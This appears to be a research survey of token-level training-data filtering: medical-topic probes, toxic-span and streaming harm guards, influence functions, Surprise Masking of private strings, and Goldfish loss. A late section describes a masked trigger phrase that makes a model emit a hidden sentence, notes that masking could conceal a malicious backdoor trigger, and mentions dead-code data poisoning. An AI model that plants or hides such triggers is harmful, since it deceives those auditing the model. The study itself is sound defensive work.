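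Filtering does little if the prompt supplies the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found this when they put relevant passages in the prompt, and Rathi and Radford suggest that large enough models might learn from just a few examples supplied by a search tool. They think filtering would still be useful in that case, because a model without the background would have to work through the subject at length in its written reasoning. That would give a separate classifier much more text in which to catch the misuse.

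## How per-token harm and topic scores are made

Labelled words are much rarer than labelled documents, so a developer who wants to mask or remove single tokens needs an inexpensive source of token labels. That source largely determines what the detector measures. Rathi and Radford built their medical classifier without any human labels and also tested the effect of inaccurate labels.

### Turning a model's features into token labels

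The labels came from applying a sparse autoencoder to the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B, an open 9-billion-parameter language model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden state from a long list of features, here about 16,000, using only a few for each token. Many of the features respond to a recognisable theme.

Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a short description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged from the description whether the feature was medical. After an automatic check removed features with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical features remained. Some were broad, such as "references to health and medical information", while another covered research on a single drug, Galafold.

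A token counts as medical if at least two of these features are active on it at four or more standard deviations above their mean. Requiring two helps to keep out biochemistry, which often activates the broad health features. This rule mostly finds keywords, but the filter should catch whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", so a token next to a medical one also becomes medical if any medical feature is active on it at all. This step repeats until no more tokens change. If "catheter" qualifies and a medical feature is even weakly active on "the", then "the" joins the span and "insert" can join after it. If no medical feature is active on "the", the span stops there and "insert" stays in the training targets.

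Rathi and Radford set these cut-offs mostly by inspecting the output, and they acknowledge that the labels are noisy. Labelling the whole corpus would mean running a 9-billion-parameter model over every page, so they labelled only 128,000 documents, about three quarters of them academic papers and the rest web pages. From these they sampled 8.2 million tokens, half medical and half not, to train a detector that takes much less compute to run.

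### Context on both sides

The detector is a linear probe on the hidden states of a small language model. An ordinary language model processes text from left to right, so its hidden state for "virus" is the same in "the virus spread through the ward" and "the virus spread through the network", although the word probably means different things. A filter for training data has the whole page available, so it can also use the words that come after.

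Rathi and Radford trained two small models on the same text, one forwards and the other backwards, and gave the probe the two models' hidden states, joined together. They compared this with BERT-style models, which also use context on both sides but learn by filling in blanked-out words.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. A detector with 90% precision and 50% recall has an F1 score of 0.64, although the plain average is 0.70. The validation tokens come from the same mix of papers and web pages as the training tokens, while the test tokens all come from educational web pages.

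| Model under the probe | F1, validation | F1, test |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, general-purpose, 395 million parameters | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| BERT-type model trained on educational web pages, 65 million | 0.808 | 0.834 |
| Forward and backward models, 61 million each | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| The same, with half the training text from medical papers | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| Scaled up to 113 million | 0.844 | 0.885 |
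| Scaled up to 224 million (final version) | 0.856 | 0.894 |

The largest gain on the test set came from switching to the forward and backward pair. The two 61-million-parameter models, 122 million parameters in total, clearly beat a general model three times that size. If the final version's 224 million parameters are the count for each model, as 61 million was, the pair has about 448 million, more than ModernBERT-large.

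These scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, including the labels that are wrong. A probe that reproduced every label would also reproduce the errors, so Rathi and Radford don't want a perfect score. They hope a simple probe, which can't memorise much, will learn the general pattern without fitting the errors.

The F1 score also depends on how common the subject is. The classifier's accuracy of 89% and F1 of 0.894 together imply that about half of the tested tokens were medical. Suppose it misses 11% of medical tokens and wrongly flags 11% of the others. In a corpus that is one-fifth medical, every 1,000 tokens would produce 178 correct flags and 88 false ones, so precision would be 67%. If only one token in 1,000 were relevant, as might be true for weapons, false flags would outnumber correct ones by more than 100 to 1. The real ratio would probably be much better, since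 most false flags should fall on text close to the subject, and a developer could raise the threshold. But an F1 of 0.89 on a balanced test is weak evidence of how well the same method would work for a rare subject.

### What bad labels do

To simulate a worse classifier, Rathi and Radford flipped its labels at random. If the classifier's accuracy is $a$ and each label flips with probability $r$, the new error rate is

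$$a\,r + (1-a)(1-r)$$

Flipping 5% of labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. In models of up to 521 million parameters trained at each noise level, the first few points of added error made filtering much less effective, and further errors had less and less effect.

However, random flips let a few tokens through from every medical topic, whereas a real classifier tends to repeat the same mistake, such as missing a drug's street name wherever it occurs. Such repeated mistakes would leave one topic almost intact and the others well hidden, and the experiment doesn't show whether this is better or worse.

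A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold so that it misses almost no target tokens, but it will then wrongly flag many others. Suppose a corpus has a million tokens, of which 200,000 are medical.

| Setting | Medical tokens flagged | Other tokens flagged | Medical tokens left | Other tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80% | 5% | 40,000 | 760,000 |
| Aggressive | 99% | 50% | 2,000 | 400,000 |

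The aggressive setting leaves a twentieth as much medical text and about half as much of everything else. A large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what is left, but it has very little medicine to learn from. Rathi and Radford tested this with loss masking at several thresholds. As the models grew, more aggressive filtering improved the trade-off between losing medicine and keeping other abilities, but it also made the models worse at everything. No developer has the unlimited compute and text that would make the argument for aggressive filtering strongest.

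Probes can also be trained on coarser labels. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole sentences or whole documents, and every token inherited that label. Probes trained on these labels were only slightly worse at matching the autoencoder's token labels. Models trained after filtering with these probes were also only slightly worse, though the gap grew with model size. About half of the tokens in a typical medical document aren't medical, so document labels are wrong for many tokens. The probes probably still work because words like "the" and "however" appear in both medical and non-medical documents, so a simple probe can't learn to flag them strongly, while "thrombus" appears almost only in medical ones.

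The researchers also tested weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels and ends up better than its teacher. They fitted a probe to a pair of models with 13 million parameters, used it to label new text, and trained a probe on the 224-million-parameter pair with those labels. The stronger probe beat the weaker one at the token level but was consistently worse at the document level. They don't explain the difference, but the amount of data may be the reason, because half of the classifier's training set contains about 4 million labelled tokens but only 64,000 labelled documents.

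The result matters because the labelling models in these experiments were far more capable than the models being trained. A frontier developer has no far more capable model to label with, and a small open model's autoencoder may lack suitable features for a specialised danger. If token classifiers do improve on weak labels, imperfect labels might be enough to start with.

### Toxic words marked by hand

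SemEval-2021 Task 5, a research competition, asked systems to find the part of an online comment that makes it toxic. Annotators highlighted the toxic word sequences in each comment, and a word counted as toxic if most of them had marked it. *MIPT-NSU-UTMN at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), a paper by one of the entrants, reports that the data contained 10,629 posts and that the organisers computed F1 over the characters of each post, then averaged over posts. In the paper's example, the toxic parts are "stupid" and a disguised swear word, each six characters long. A system that finds only "stupid" has perfect precision and a recall of one half, for an F1 of 0.67.

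According to *ToxiSpanSE* (2023), 91 teams entered and the winner scored 70.83%. That score isn't comparable with the 0.894 for medicine, because the task and scoring differ, but it suggests that toxic spans are hard to identify. Some of the difficulty comes from the labels. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) shows comments in which annotators marked harmless words or missed toxic ones. It also reports that spans averaged 2.29 words and the longest was 176.

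SLUNG could use a detector of this kind in place of its sentence labels. But *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) notes that the competition data contain only toxic comments. Training on these alone does little to teach a system when a comment contains nothing to flag, which matters because nearly all pretraining text is harmless. The paper addressed this by adding comments that most raters had marked as not toxic.

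### Moderation models that score each token as it appears

Streaming guards, which are models that check a chatbot's reply as the chatbot writes it, are a newer source of token scores. Older guards check only the finished reply, so the user either waits for the check or has already read the harmful part.

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, built a training set called FineHarm for such a guard. They started with whole replies labelled harmful or benign and tried two ways to label the individual words. The first compared the probabilities from an uncensored model with those from a safety-trained version of it, which resembles excess loss with a different pair of models. The second asked a strong language model to pick out the harmful words. Neither gave reasonable labels when they checked the results by hand.

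They settled on a rule based on grammar. A language model labels each sentence, and every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence counts as harmful, while words such as "the" and "because" don't. If the six-token passage were a harmful sentence, "derivative", "equals" and the insult would all be labeled harmful. The rule labels about a third of the words in harmful replies as harmful. It is crude, and it nearly reverses Rathi and Radford's decision to include the small words in the span.

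The resulting guard, the Streaming Content Monitor, gives each new token a harm score. It learns from both the token labels and the label of the whole reply, with a penalty for inconsistency, such as classifying a reply as harmful without flagging any token in it. The guard stops the chatbot after flagging a set number of tokens. The table shows F1, averaged over harmful and benign replies, for classifiers built on Qwen2.5 models.

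| Size | Ordinary classifier, whole reply | Ordinary classifier, while the reply appears | Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

It reached these scores after reading an average of 18% of a harmful reply. Requiring more flagged tokens before stopping raised precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and lowered recall from 0.99 to 0.91.

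These are scores for whole replies, so they don't show that the flagged tokens are the harmful ones. In one example, a reply says that poaching is illegal, then continues "However, for those who are determined" and gives a guide. The monitor flags "However", which makes sense if the aim is to stop the guide before it starts. Used as a training mask, the same score would mask a harmless word, so a forecast of harm isn't quite the right score for deciding which words a model shouldn't learn to write.

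Li and colleagues did use the scores as training weights in preference optimisation. In the standard method, every token of the rejected response counts equally. They multiplied each token's term by its harm score $s_t$:

$$\phi_s = \gamma\sum_t s_t \log\frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is a token of the rejected response, $x$ is the prompt, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $\gamma$ is a constant. A token with a score near zero contributes almost nothing to the loss, so training mostly makes the harmful words less likely. On an uncensored 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this method received an average harmlessness rating of 5.9 out of 10 from GPT-4.1 over five categories, compared with 4.9 for the standard method. Helpfulness fell from 5.6 to 5.4. The researchers call the test preliminary, and it does not cover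 pretraining or masks.

Qwen3Guard comes in two versions, one that judges whole texts and a streaming one that scores each token as safe, controversial or unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains how the Qwen team found controversial examples for the training data. The team trained one model on extra safe examples and another on extra unsafe ones, which shifted their thresholds in opposite directions, and labelled as controversial whatever the two disagreed on. On seven English tests of replies, the whole-text version averaged an F1 of 82.0 at 0.6 billion parameters and 83.7 at 4 billion, though these averages are slightly inflated because they use the better of two settings for each test. The report describes the streaming version as only modestly less accurate. The team used the whole-text version to provide feedback for training a chatbot, but used the streaming version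 only to intervene during generation.

More recent guards try to avoid token labels. *NExT-Guard* (2026) reads token risk from the internal features of an existing guard without further training, much as Rathi and Radford used an autoencoder's features. *ADTGuard* (2026) starts from labels for whole replies and during training builds token targets from the risk it currently predicts at each point. The paper reports that it matches or beats the best existing guards with 16 million trainable parameters. These methods could be useful for filtering, since labels for whole texts are much easier to get. However, *ADTGuard* leaves the chatbot it protects frozen, so its scores train only the guard.

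*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) is technically close to the medical probe. It applies a linear classifier to the last hidden state of a 0.8-billion-parameter model and produces a verdict at every token in one pass through a reply. The main difference is that it reads only from left to right. *FreoStream* (2026) identifies the lack of future tokens as a weakness of streaming guards in general. A training-data filter has the full text available, so reusing a streaming guard as a filter would ignore the later tokens for no benefit.

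False flags also matter more for a guard than for a loss mask. *NExT-Guard*'s tests count a reply as unsafe if a guard triggers anywhere in it. Under that rule, a guard that wrongly flagged one harmless token in 1,000, independently each time, would block 39% of harmless 500-token replies. A loss mask with the same error rate would remove 0.1% of the harmless training targets, which hardly matters. *SentGuard* (2026) criticises token-level guards for frequent false positives and scores sentences instead, and *PGuard* (2026) can pass flagged content to a slower model for another check.

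### Scoring a token by its influence

Training on a token can improve a model's medical knowledge even if the token isn't about medicine, and a topic classifier would not flag such a token. Influence functions directly estimate how giving a training example slightly more weight would change the model. Coalson and colleagues used them to choose toxic tokens, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto applied them to language models of up to 52 billion parameters.

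Let $f$ be the behaviour of interest, such as the log-probability of a correct answer. The influence of a training example $z$ on it is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z)$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell(z)$ determines the direction in which the example pushes the parameters, and $\nabla f$ shows whether moving that way makes the behaviour more likely. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss on all the training data curves in each direction. Where it curves sharply, even a small change to the parameters raises the loss on the rest of the data, so the example moves them less.

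Suppose the model has two parameters, and an example pushes them upwards by 4 and 1. If the curvature is 8 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second, dividing each push by its curvature gives the actual changes, 0.5 and 2. If the behaviour depends equally on both parameters, four fifths of the influence comes from the second. AlphaToken compares gradients without dividing by curvature, so it would attribute most of the effect to the first.

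The derivation assumes the model has been trained to the exact minimum of its loss, which no language model reaches. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) uses an approximation that stays well defined for models that haven't reached that minimum. The approximation describes only small changes around the trained model and can't capture reorganisations during training.

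Grosse and colleagues also split each document's influence among its tokens and found it very unevenly spread. In some sequences it came from one phrase or sentence. Rathi and Radford cite this evidence in favour of token filtering, but it consists mainly of heatmaps of selected examples. Grosse and colleagues also warn that it is hard to tell much from whether a single token's influence is positive or negative.

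The simplest way to split the gradient, by the position where each part arises, is also misleading. If "George" matters as a target in "President George Washington", the heatmap highlights "President", because the model predicts "George" at that position. The gradient at a position also depends on all earlier tokens and on the losses of later tokens.

Grosse and colleagues defined two better measures. A token's output influence is the effect of changing the weight of its own loss, which is what loss masking does. Its input influence is the effect of scaling the vector that represents the token when the model reads it. For the prompt "Water is composed of" with the answer "hydrogen and oxygen", the most influential text was an article about hydrogen cars that contains the same statement. Input influence was highest on "water" and output influence was highest on "hydrogen". Masking the loss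 on "water" would therefore do little to stop a model from learning this fact, while masking the loss on "hydrogen" should do much more.

They compute output influence with a shortcut that turns out to look familiar. Take a very small step of size $\alpha$ from the trained parameters $\theta$ to new parameters $\theta'$, in the direction that makes the answer more likely after correcting for curvature. Then token $t$ has an output influence of approximately

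$$\frac{\ell_t(\theta) - \ell_t(\theta')}{\alpha}$$

This is Rho-1's excess loss divided by $\alpha$, with the adjusted model as the reference. Rho-1 trains its actual reference model with three ordinary passes over curated text, which is a much longer step, so its excess loss is only loosely related to influence. Still, the connection is consistent with Rho-1's dependence on its curated text, which sets the direction of that step.

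The compute required is a serious obstacle. Searching the entire pretraining corpus for influential text means computing a gradient for every sequence, which would take as much compute as pretraining, and the researchers would have to repeat it for every question they ask about the model. They reduced the work by searching only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the question, or by compressing the gradients of many questions so that hundreds could share one search. They could still cover only a fraction of the corpus. A developer who wanted a single score, such as the effect on average medical accuracy, would need only one search. Once the direction is known, the shortcut for output influence needs just two forward passes over the text, which takes less compute than pretraining but far more than a small classifier.

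### Topic, harm and influence

The three kinds of score can differ on the same words. A nursing manual's instruction to insert a catheter is medical, harmless, and probably a good source of medical skill, so a topic score flags it and a harm score shouldn't. The policy behind *HaloGuard 2.0* treats academic and defensive framing as safe and practical help with something dangerous as unsafe, so the same chemical fact could be acceptable in a lecture and unacceptable in a recipe. A topic classifier would flag it in both.

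Influence differs from both because it depends on the model and the ability in question as well as the text. A page on protein structure might make a model better at pharmacology without mentioning a drug. Marosi and Antal's chess models learned much of how to answer a check from games that contained no checks, which a check detector would not have flagged. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier measures related knowledge, not influence, and suggest filtering by influence as future work. A developer may also need to keep a high-influence token if it supports a wanted ability just as strongly.

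Influence estimates may not be good enough for making these scores yet. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that they performed poorly on a range of tasks. It attributes the poor results to errors in the approximations, uncertainty about whether the models had finished training, and a mismatch between changes in parameters and changes in behaviour. The reliable check is to retrain the model without the supposedly influential text, but this takes a lot of compute even in small studies. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traced how models learn grammar, retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

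Coalson and colleagues penalised the tokens chosen by influence but removed the examples chosen by a toxicity classifier, so their results don't establish whether influence picks better tokens than the classifier does. A fair test would apply the same mask or penalty to both sets of tokens.

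## Surprise Masking: keeping private strings out of the loss

Topic and harm classifiers recognise text that resembles their labelled examples. A password or an account number has no topic and may not resemble any of those examples, but a language model that hasn't seen it will predict it very poorly. *Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) uses this to keep private strings out of the loss. It runs the training text through a public reference model and masks the loss on the passages that the model predicts worst.

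Surprise Masking distinguishes private content from sensitive content. An email address that appears on many public web pages is sensitive, but the method may not flag it because the reference model may already predict it well. The method targets high-entropy secrets such as passwords and API keys, and it only works if the reference model never trained on them.

### Windows, votes and copies

The reference model's average loss over a short window $w$ of $n$ tokens is

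$$L_w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in w} \ell_j^{\mathrm{ref}}$$

and the simplest version of the method masks every token in a window whose average reaches a threshold $\tau$. With one-token windows and a threshold of 6, the only masked token in the six-token passage is the session code, whose reference loss is 8.8. The other five losses add up to 12.7, so the training loss is 2.54.

When excess loss keeps half of the passage, it also drops the session code, but it drops "the" too. Surprise Masking never drops a token just for being easy to predict. It has no quota, so a page without surprising strings keeps all its tokens in the loss. The most similar method is selective token masking, which drops surprising tokens to prevent forgetting.

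Real secrets usually span several tokens, some of them easy to predict, so a rule for single tokens would leave the predictable ones unmasked. Longer windows cover them but also mask neighbouring words. The table shows two-token windows on the same passage.

| Window | Average reference loss |
|---|---|
| "the", "derivative" | 0.6 |
| "derivative", "equals" | 1.0 |
| "equals", session code | 4.9 |
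| session code, insult | 6.7 |
| insult, "because" | 2.9 |

A threshold of 4 selects two windows, which would mask "equals", the session code and the insult. Consensus masking reduces unnecessary masking by requiring a token to appear in several selected windows. If the rule requires two, only the session code is masked.

Another rule, duplicate propagation, masks every exact copy of a masked string in the same user's data. A reference model may assign a password high surprisal the first time it appears in a file and low surprisal the second time, because it can copy the earlier occurrence. Without this rule, the second copy could stay in the loss.

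The researchers estimate that running the reference model costs about 70 cents per million tokens. This is trivial for a fine-tuning set, but scoring a trillion-token pretraining corpus would cost about $700,000.

### Private values in code

To test the method, Tyagi and colleagues simulated a developer who fine-tunes a model on users' code. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to use ExStruct, a programming library released after the model's training data ended. Before fine-tuning, the model solved none of the test tasks. Of the 11,250 chats in the fine-tuning set, 10,000 contained one of 100 invented private values, each repeated in 100 chats. The values were usernames, file paths, account IDs and recovery credentials.

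The simulated attacker gets roughly the first three quarters of a value and samples 128 continuations from the model. An approximate extraction succeeds if the token edit distance between at least one continuation and the missing part is at most 35% of that part's length. Coding ability is the share of prompts the model solves in at least one of five attempts.

GPT-OSS-20B was also the reference model, so excess loss would have been zero for every token at the start and couldn't have distinguished between them. The researchers chose a threshold that caught 95% of the private tokens in a labelled validation set, then compared several ways of treating the flagged tokens. The first two rows are averages of three runs, and the others come from a single run.

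| Treatment of flagged tokens | Approximate extraction | Exact extraction | Coding prompts solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 66.3% | 54.3% | 60.6% |
| Mask the loss | 2.3% | 0.0% | 66.9% |
| Keep the loss, hide them from later tokens | 4.0% | 3.0% | 50.0% |
| Mask the loss and hide them | 4.0% | 0.0% | 67.7% |
| Reduce their gradient to a quarter | 32.0% | 29.0% | 50.0% |
| Cap their gradient (to 7% on average) | 4.0% | 1.0% | 59.3% |
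| Discard every chat that has one | 2.0% | 0.0% | 28.0% |

Masking the loss nearly eliminated extraction, and the improvement in coding score may be noise. Also hiding the masked tokens from later tokens made no clear difference. In Rathi and Radford's medical models, by contrast, removing tokens from the input made the knowledge much harder to recover than masking did. Whether a credential stays in the context probably matters much less because, unlike a medical term, a random string doesn't help the model predict the surrounding text.

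Reducing the gradient to a quarter still left about half of the extraction, probably because each value appeared so often that the weakened gradients added up. Discarding flagged chats protected the values but left only 293 of the 11,250 chats. Since 1,250 chats contained no private value, the method must have flagged something in at least three quarters of these clean chats. These false flags did little harm when the model lost only a few tokens per chat, but they make the method unsuitable for filtering whole documents.

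A partial mask protects much less. With a threshold meant to catch half of the private tokens, extraction fell to 32.7% over 128 samples, but an attacker who took only one sample still succeeded 22.3% of the time, compared with 24.7% without masking. The model probably memorises the values the mask misses almost as well as before. Moderate thresholds also protected some kinds of value much better than others. With a threshold meant to catch 70% of private tokens, the attacker still recovered 41.3% of the account IDs and 36% of the file paths, but only 6.7% of the recovery credentials.

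Tyagi and colleagues also trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch. The extraction rate fell from 97% with ordinary training to 18% with masking at an intermediate threshold and 2% at the strictest. Masking the same number of tokens at random left it above 90%. All the models first trained without masking on 250 million tokens, including 1.7 million from the code with private values. Masking began only in the ten further passes over that code, so the experiment resembles continual pretraining more than masking from the start.

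### Coding habits

The researchers used a second dataset to test the method on habits that a password scanner would never look for. Ten invented users each had a harmless habit, such as ending every Python statement with a semicolon or putting double parentheses around values. Such habits could help identify who wrote a piece of code. For this test, the researchers used a local version of the method, which ranks each two-token window against up to 64 neighbours instead of applying one threshold everywhere.

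The table shows how often at least one of five solutions displayed the habit, and how often at least one worked. The Goldfish rows each come from a single run, and the row for the true spans averages two runs.

| Fine-tuning | Habit displayed | Coding tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.6% | 35.0% |
| Mask the true spans | 1.0% | 39.2% |
| Surprise Masking, lightest setting | 1.3% | 38.3% |
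| Random masking, same number of tokens | 8.5% | 37.8% |
| Surprise Masking, middle setting | 0.8% | 20.6% |
| Random masking, same number of tokens | 2.8% | 33.9% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 23.9% | 40.0% |
| Goldfish loss, one token in three | 19.8% | 16.7% |
| Goldfish loss, one token in two | 20.7% | 8.3% |

The lightest setting did almost as well as masking the true spans. However, random masking achieved about two thirds as much reduction, so much of the benefit didn't depend on finding the habits. At the middle setting, Surprise Masking damaged coding much more than random masking did, probably because ExStruct's function names were also new to the reference model, so a stricter rule masked what the developer wanted to teach.

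The results in pretraining were more mixed. Habits appeared in 32.4% of tasks after ordinary training and in 4% to 8% with the lighter masks, compared with 14% to 15% with random masking. But the loss on correct solutions rose from 1.20 to about 1.33. Masking only the true spans kept it at 1.20, so the increase came from masking text that was flagged by mistake.

### A trained filter and a fixed rule

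The OpenAI Privacy Filter is a token classifier trained to find fixed categories of personal information. It preserved coding ability in both experiments, but it barely reduced extraction of the private values and did not reduce the habits, which fit none of its categories.

The Goldfish loss uses no learned score. Hans and colleagues introduced it in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) to stop models from reciting their training text. It masks about one in every $k$ tokens, using a hash of the preceding tokens to choose which ones. A hash function always turns the same input into the same random-looking number, so a passage copied onto many web pages has the same tokens masked each time. If the choice were random on every occurrence, the model would eventually train on every token in the passage.

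Suppose that a model has memorised a passage and gives each trained token a probability $p$, but can only guess the masked ones, with probability $q$. For $k = 3$, its chance of reciting $n$ tokens exactly is

$$p^{2n/3}\,q^{n/3}$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $q = 0.3$, masking reduces the chance of reciting 30 tokens from 74% to about one in 200,000.

Masking even a small share of tokens reduces memorization of long passages. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports tests on models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, with only 2% of tokens masked from the loss. After 128 exposures, the 8-billion-parameter model trained without masking scored above 0.95 on most test passages from books, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The models trained with masking, called Goldfish models, stayed below 0.4 and had similar or better scores on general benchmarks.

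Tyagi and colleagues masked far more tokens, a third or half of them, which partly explains the poor coding scores. The fixed hash may also have hurt. In a dataset about one library, the same line of code recurs constantly, and if the hash masks a function name after a common phrase, the model never trains on that name in that place. A 2% version would do less damage but would protect short secrets poorly. A 12-token password would have a 78% chance of having no tokens masked.

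### Finding secrets to delete

Some developers want to delete secrets from a dataset before they release it. Every false positive then damages the data, whereas in training it only removes a target from the loss. Tyagi and colleagues tested this use on CredData, a collection of credentials from real code with the actual secrets replaced. Surprise ranked the characters well, with an AUROC of 0.900, but the F1 score was only 0.471. Secrets are rare, which lowers F1 but not AUROC, and any single threshold masked too much ordinary code. Surprise Masking beat two rule-based scanners but did worse than the Privacy Filter and another specialised detector.

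The results were much worse on PIIBench, which labels 82 types of personal information in ordinary text. The first row of the table is calculated from the share of the benchmark's characters that are personal information, about 16%.

| Detector | F1 on PIIBench |
|---|---|
| Flag every character | 0.274 |
| Surprise Masking | 0.280 |
| Surprise Masking with prompts | 0.286 |
| Privacy Filter, default output | 0.325 |
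| Privacy Filter, tuned threshold | 0.513 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned for the task | 0.785 |

Surprise Masking was barely better than flagging everything, because names, dates and cities are personal but often easy to predict. The prompted version, which compares each token's probability under instructions to keep and to remove identifying details, helped very little. Surprise also misses people who can be identified from several ordinary facts together. On a benchmark of biographical transcripts, an attacker identified 90% of the people after the method had deleted about 1% of the text, compared with 45% after the Privacy Filter had deleted a similar amount.

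It did best at finding dead code, useless lines that an attacker inserts to manipulate a model trained on the data. It scored 0.639 on this task, compared with the 0.240 published for DePA, a detector built for this purpose. The researchers recreated the poisoned programs because the originals weren't available, so the two scores come from different data.

### Predicting where it will work

Tyagi and colleagues say they can predict the method's success from how well surprise separates unwanted text from the rest. They measured this separation by AUROC in eleven settings, both on a labelled validation set and on the data where they meant to apply the method. The two AUROCs differed by at most 0.03 in nine of the settings. The AUROCs ranged from 0.50 (chance) for telling invented citations from real ones to 1.00 for risky financial advice. A model had written the safe advice for that last comparison,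 which may have made it easy to spot.

Validation was most misleading for a test of whether documents reveal information that a policy forbids, whose AUROC fell from 0.74 on 22 synthetic validation documents to 0.53 on the real ones. A developer with only a few synthetic examples could easily be misled in the same way.

Most of the evidence concerns the quality of the mask. Only two of the eleven settings involved training a model, too few to show that separation predicts what a trained model will reveal. The lightest mask almost eliminated the coding habits, which had an AUROC of 0.78, but the result was poor for credentials, which had an AUROC of 0.900 under the score used for deletion. Tyagi and colleagues advise developers to test extraction and task performance separately. Developers also need labelled examples that resemble the real data, which limits the advantage over a trained detector.

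### What masked text still teaches

In *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, Kosireddy and Lucas (2025) tested masking when the location of the private text is already known. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Enron emails, 100 of which had an invented person's signature added, with address and phone number. When prompted with the person's name, the model trained without masking reproduced the signature in all 100 samples, while the model trained with masking never did. Given an empty prompt, the model trained without masking still produced the signature 47% of the time.

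The second experiment shows that masked text can still control what a model writes. The phrase "milk represent particular" was inserted into 100 emails, along with a final sentence stating that the email had been modified for research. The phrase acts as a trigger for that sentence, which a company could use to prove that a copied model is its own. When the prompt contained the phrase, the model trained with the phrase masked added the sentence in 89% of samples, compared with 75% for the ordinary model. The masked model never wrote the phrase unprompted, while the ordinary one did in 6% of samples. Both experiments used one small model, and the first counted only exact matches, but the result is consistent with gradients from later tokens flowing back through the masked ones. Masking could also hide a malicious trigger from anyone who searches for it in the model's output.

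Personal data often appears only in the inputs during fine-tuning, because developers usually mask the prompt. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) studies models fine-tuned on texts such as health records, where names appear in the inputs but never in the targets. Its attack gives the model the real text that came just before a name and checks whether the model completes it with the name. Tyagi and colleagues gave their attacker part of the value but none of the surrounding code, so their 2.3% figure is little guide to what someone with an anonymised copy of the file could extract.

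Masked text also affects how well a model memorises the text it trains on. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to rewrite emails whose correct answers ended with a secret four-digit code. When the masked input also contained the code, the models learned to copy it and couldn't recall it later without the input, even after many repetitions. When the code was redacted from the input, the models had to store it, and recall could become reliable. A developer who deletes a password from users' prompts but misses a copy in the responses could therefore make memorisation worse than if they had left both copies in place.

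Schwarzschild and colleagues, four of whom also worked on Surprise Masking, found that measurements of memorisation depend heavily on the experiment's design. Codes that appeared only twice showed clear signs of memorisation when the same training run included codes repeated up to 64 times, but none when every code appeared twice. Extraction rates for values that each appear in exactly 100 chats may therefore not carry over to real user data, in which some secrets appear once and others thousands of times.

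Tyagi and colleagues state that their method gives no formal privacy guarantee, because a model can still learn a masked string's information from context or repeated exposure. They do prove a narrower result for the simplest version of the method. If a string of $m$ tokens stays entirely unmasked, its probability under the reference model is at least

$$e^{-n\tau\lceil m/n\rceil}$$

where $\lceil m/n\rceil$ is $m/n$ rounded up. With four-token windows and a threshold of 2, an unmasked eight-token string has a probability of at least about one in 9 million, so anyone with the public model could eventually generate it by chance. The proof doesn't cover consensus masking, which the experiments with private values used. It also concerns the reference model, and a model that has trained on 100 copies of an unmasked string may produce it far more readily.

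## When masking the right tokens does not help

Masking can fail even when it covers the right tokens. Yuan and colleagues put errors into the training text themselves, so they knew which tokens were wrong without relying on a detector. When the errors were plausible words, masking their loss undid none of the damage, probably because these errors did more harm as context than as targets.

### One stream to read and one to predict

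Ordinary training uses the same text as the input and as the answer key, so a bad token always enters both roles at once. To separate them, Yuan and colleagues write the loss with two streams, a context stream $c$ that the model reads and a target stream $y$ that it learns to predict:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; c, y) = \sum_i -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid c_{<i})$$

If both streams are the original text, this is the ordinary loss. We can corrupt a copy of the text by replacing some of its tokens. Replacement doesn't move the other tokens, so the copy stays aligned with the original and can be used as either stream. For example, the original might read "the derivative equals" and the copy "the integral equals".

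| Condition | Training example at the wrong word | Training example just after it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | "the" → "derivative" | "the derivative" → "equals" |
| Noise in the targets only | "the" → "integral" | "the derivative" → "equals" |
| Noise in the context only | "the" → "derivative" | "the integral" → "equals" |
| Noise in both | "the" → "integral" | "the integral" → "equals" |

The last row corresponds to ordinary training on corrupted text. All three noisy conditions have the same wrong tokens in the same places, so they differ only in the role those tokens play in training. The researchers trained a model under each condition and measured its average loss on clean held-out text. They call the increase over the clean model's loss the "damage".

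### Random errors and plausible errors

The experiment used two kinds of corrupted text. Random errors were tokens drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary. For plausible errors, a small frozen language model ranked the possible next tokens given the clean text up to that point, and the replacement was a token ranked between 10th and 50th that was also a complete English word of at least four letters. The top nine were excluded because they often include the original word or a close variant. Neither method used the text that followed.

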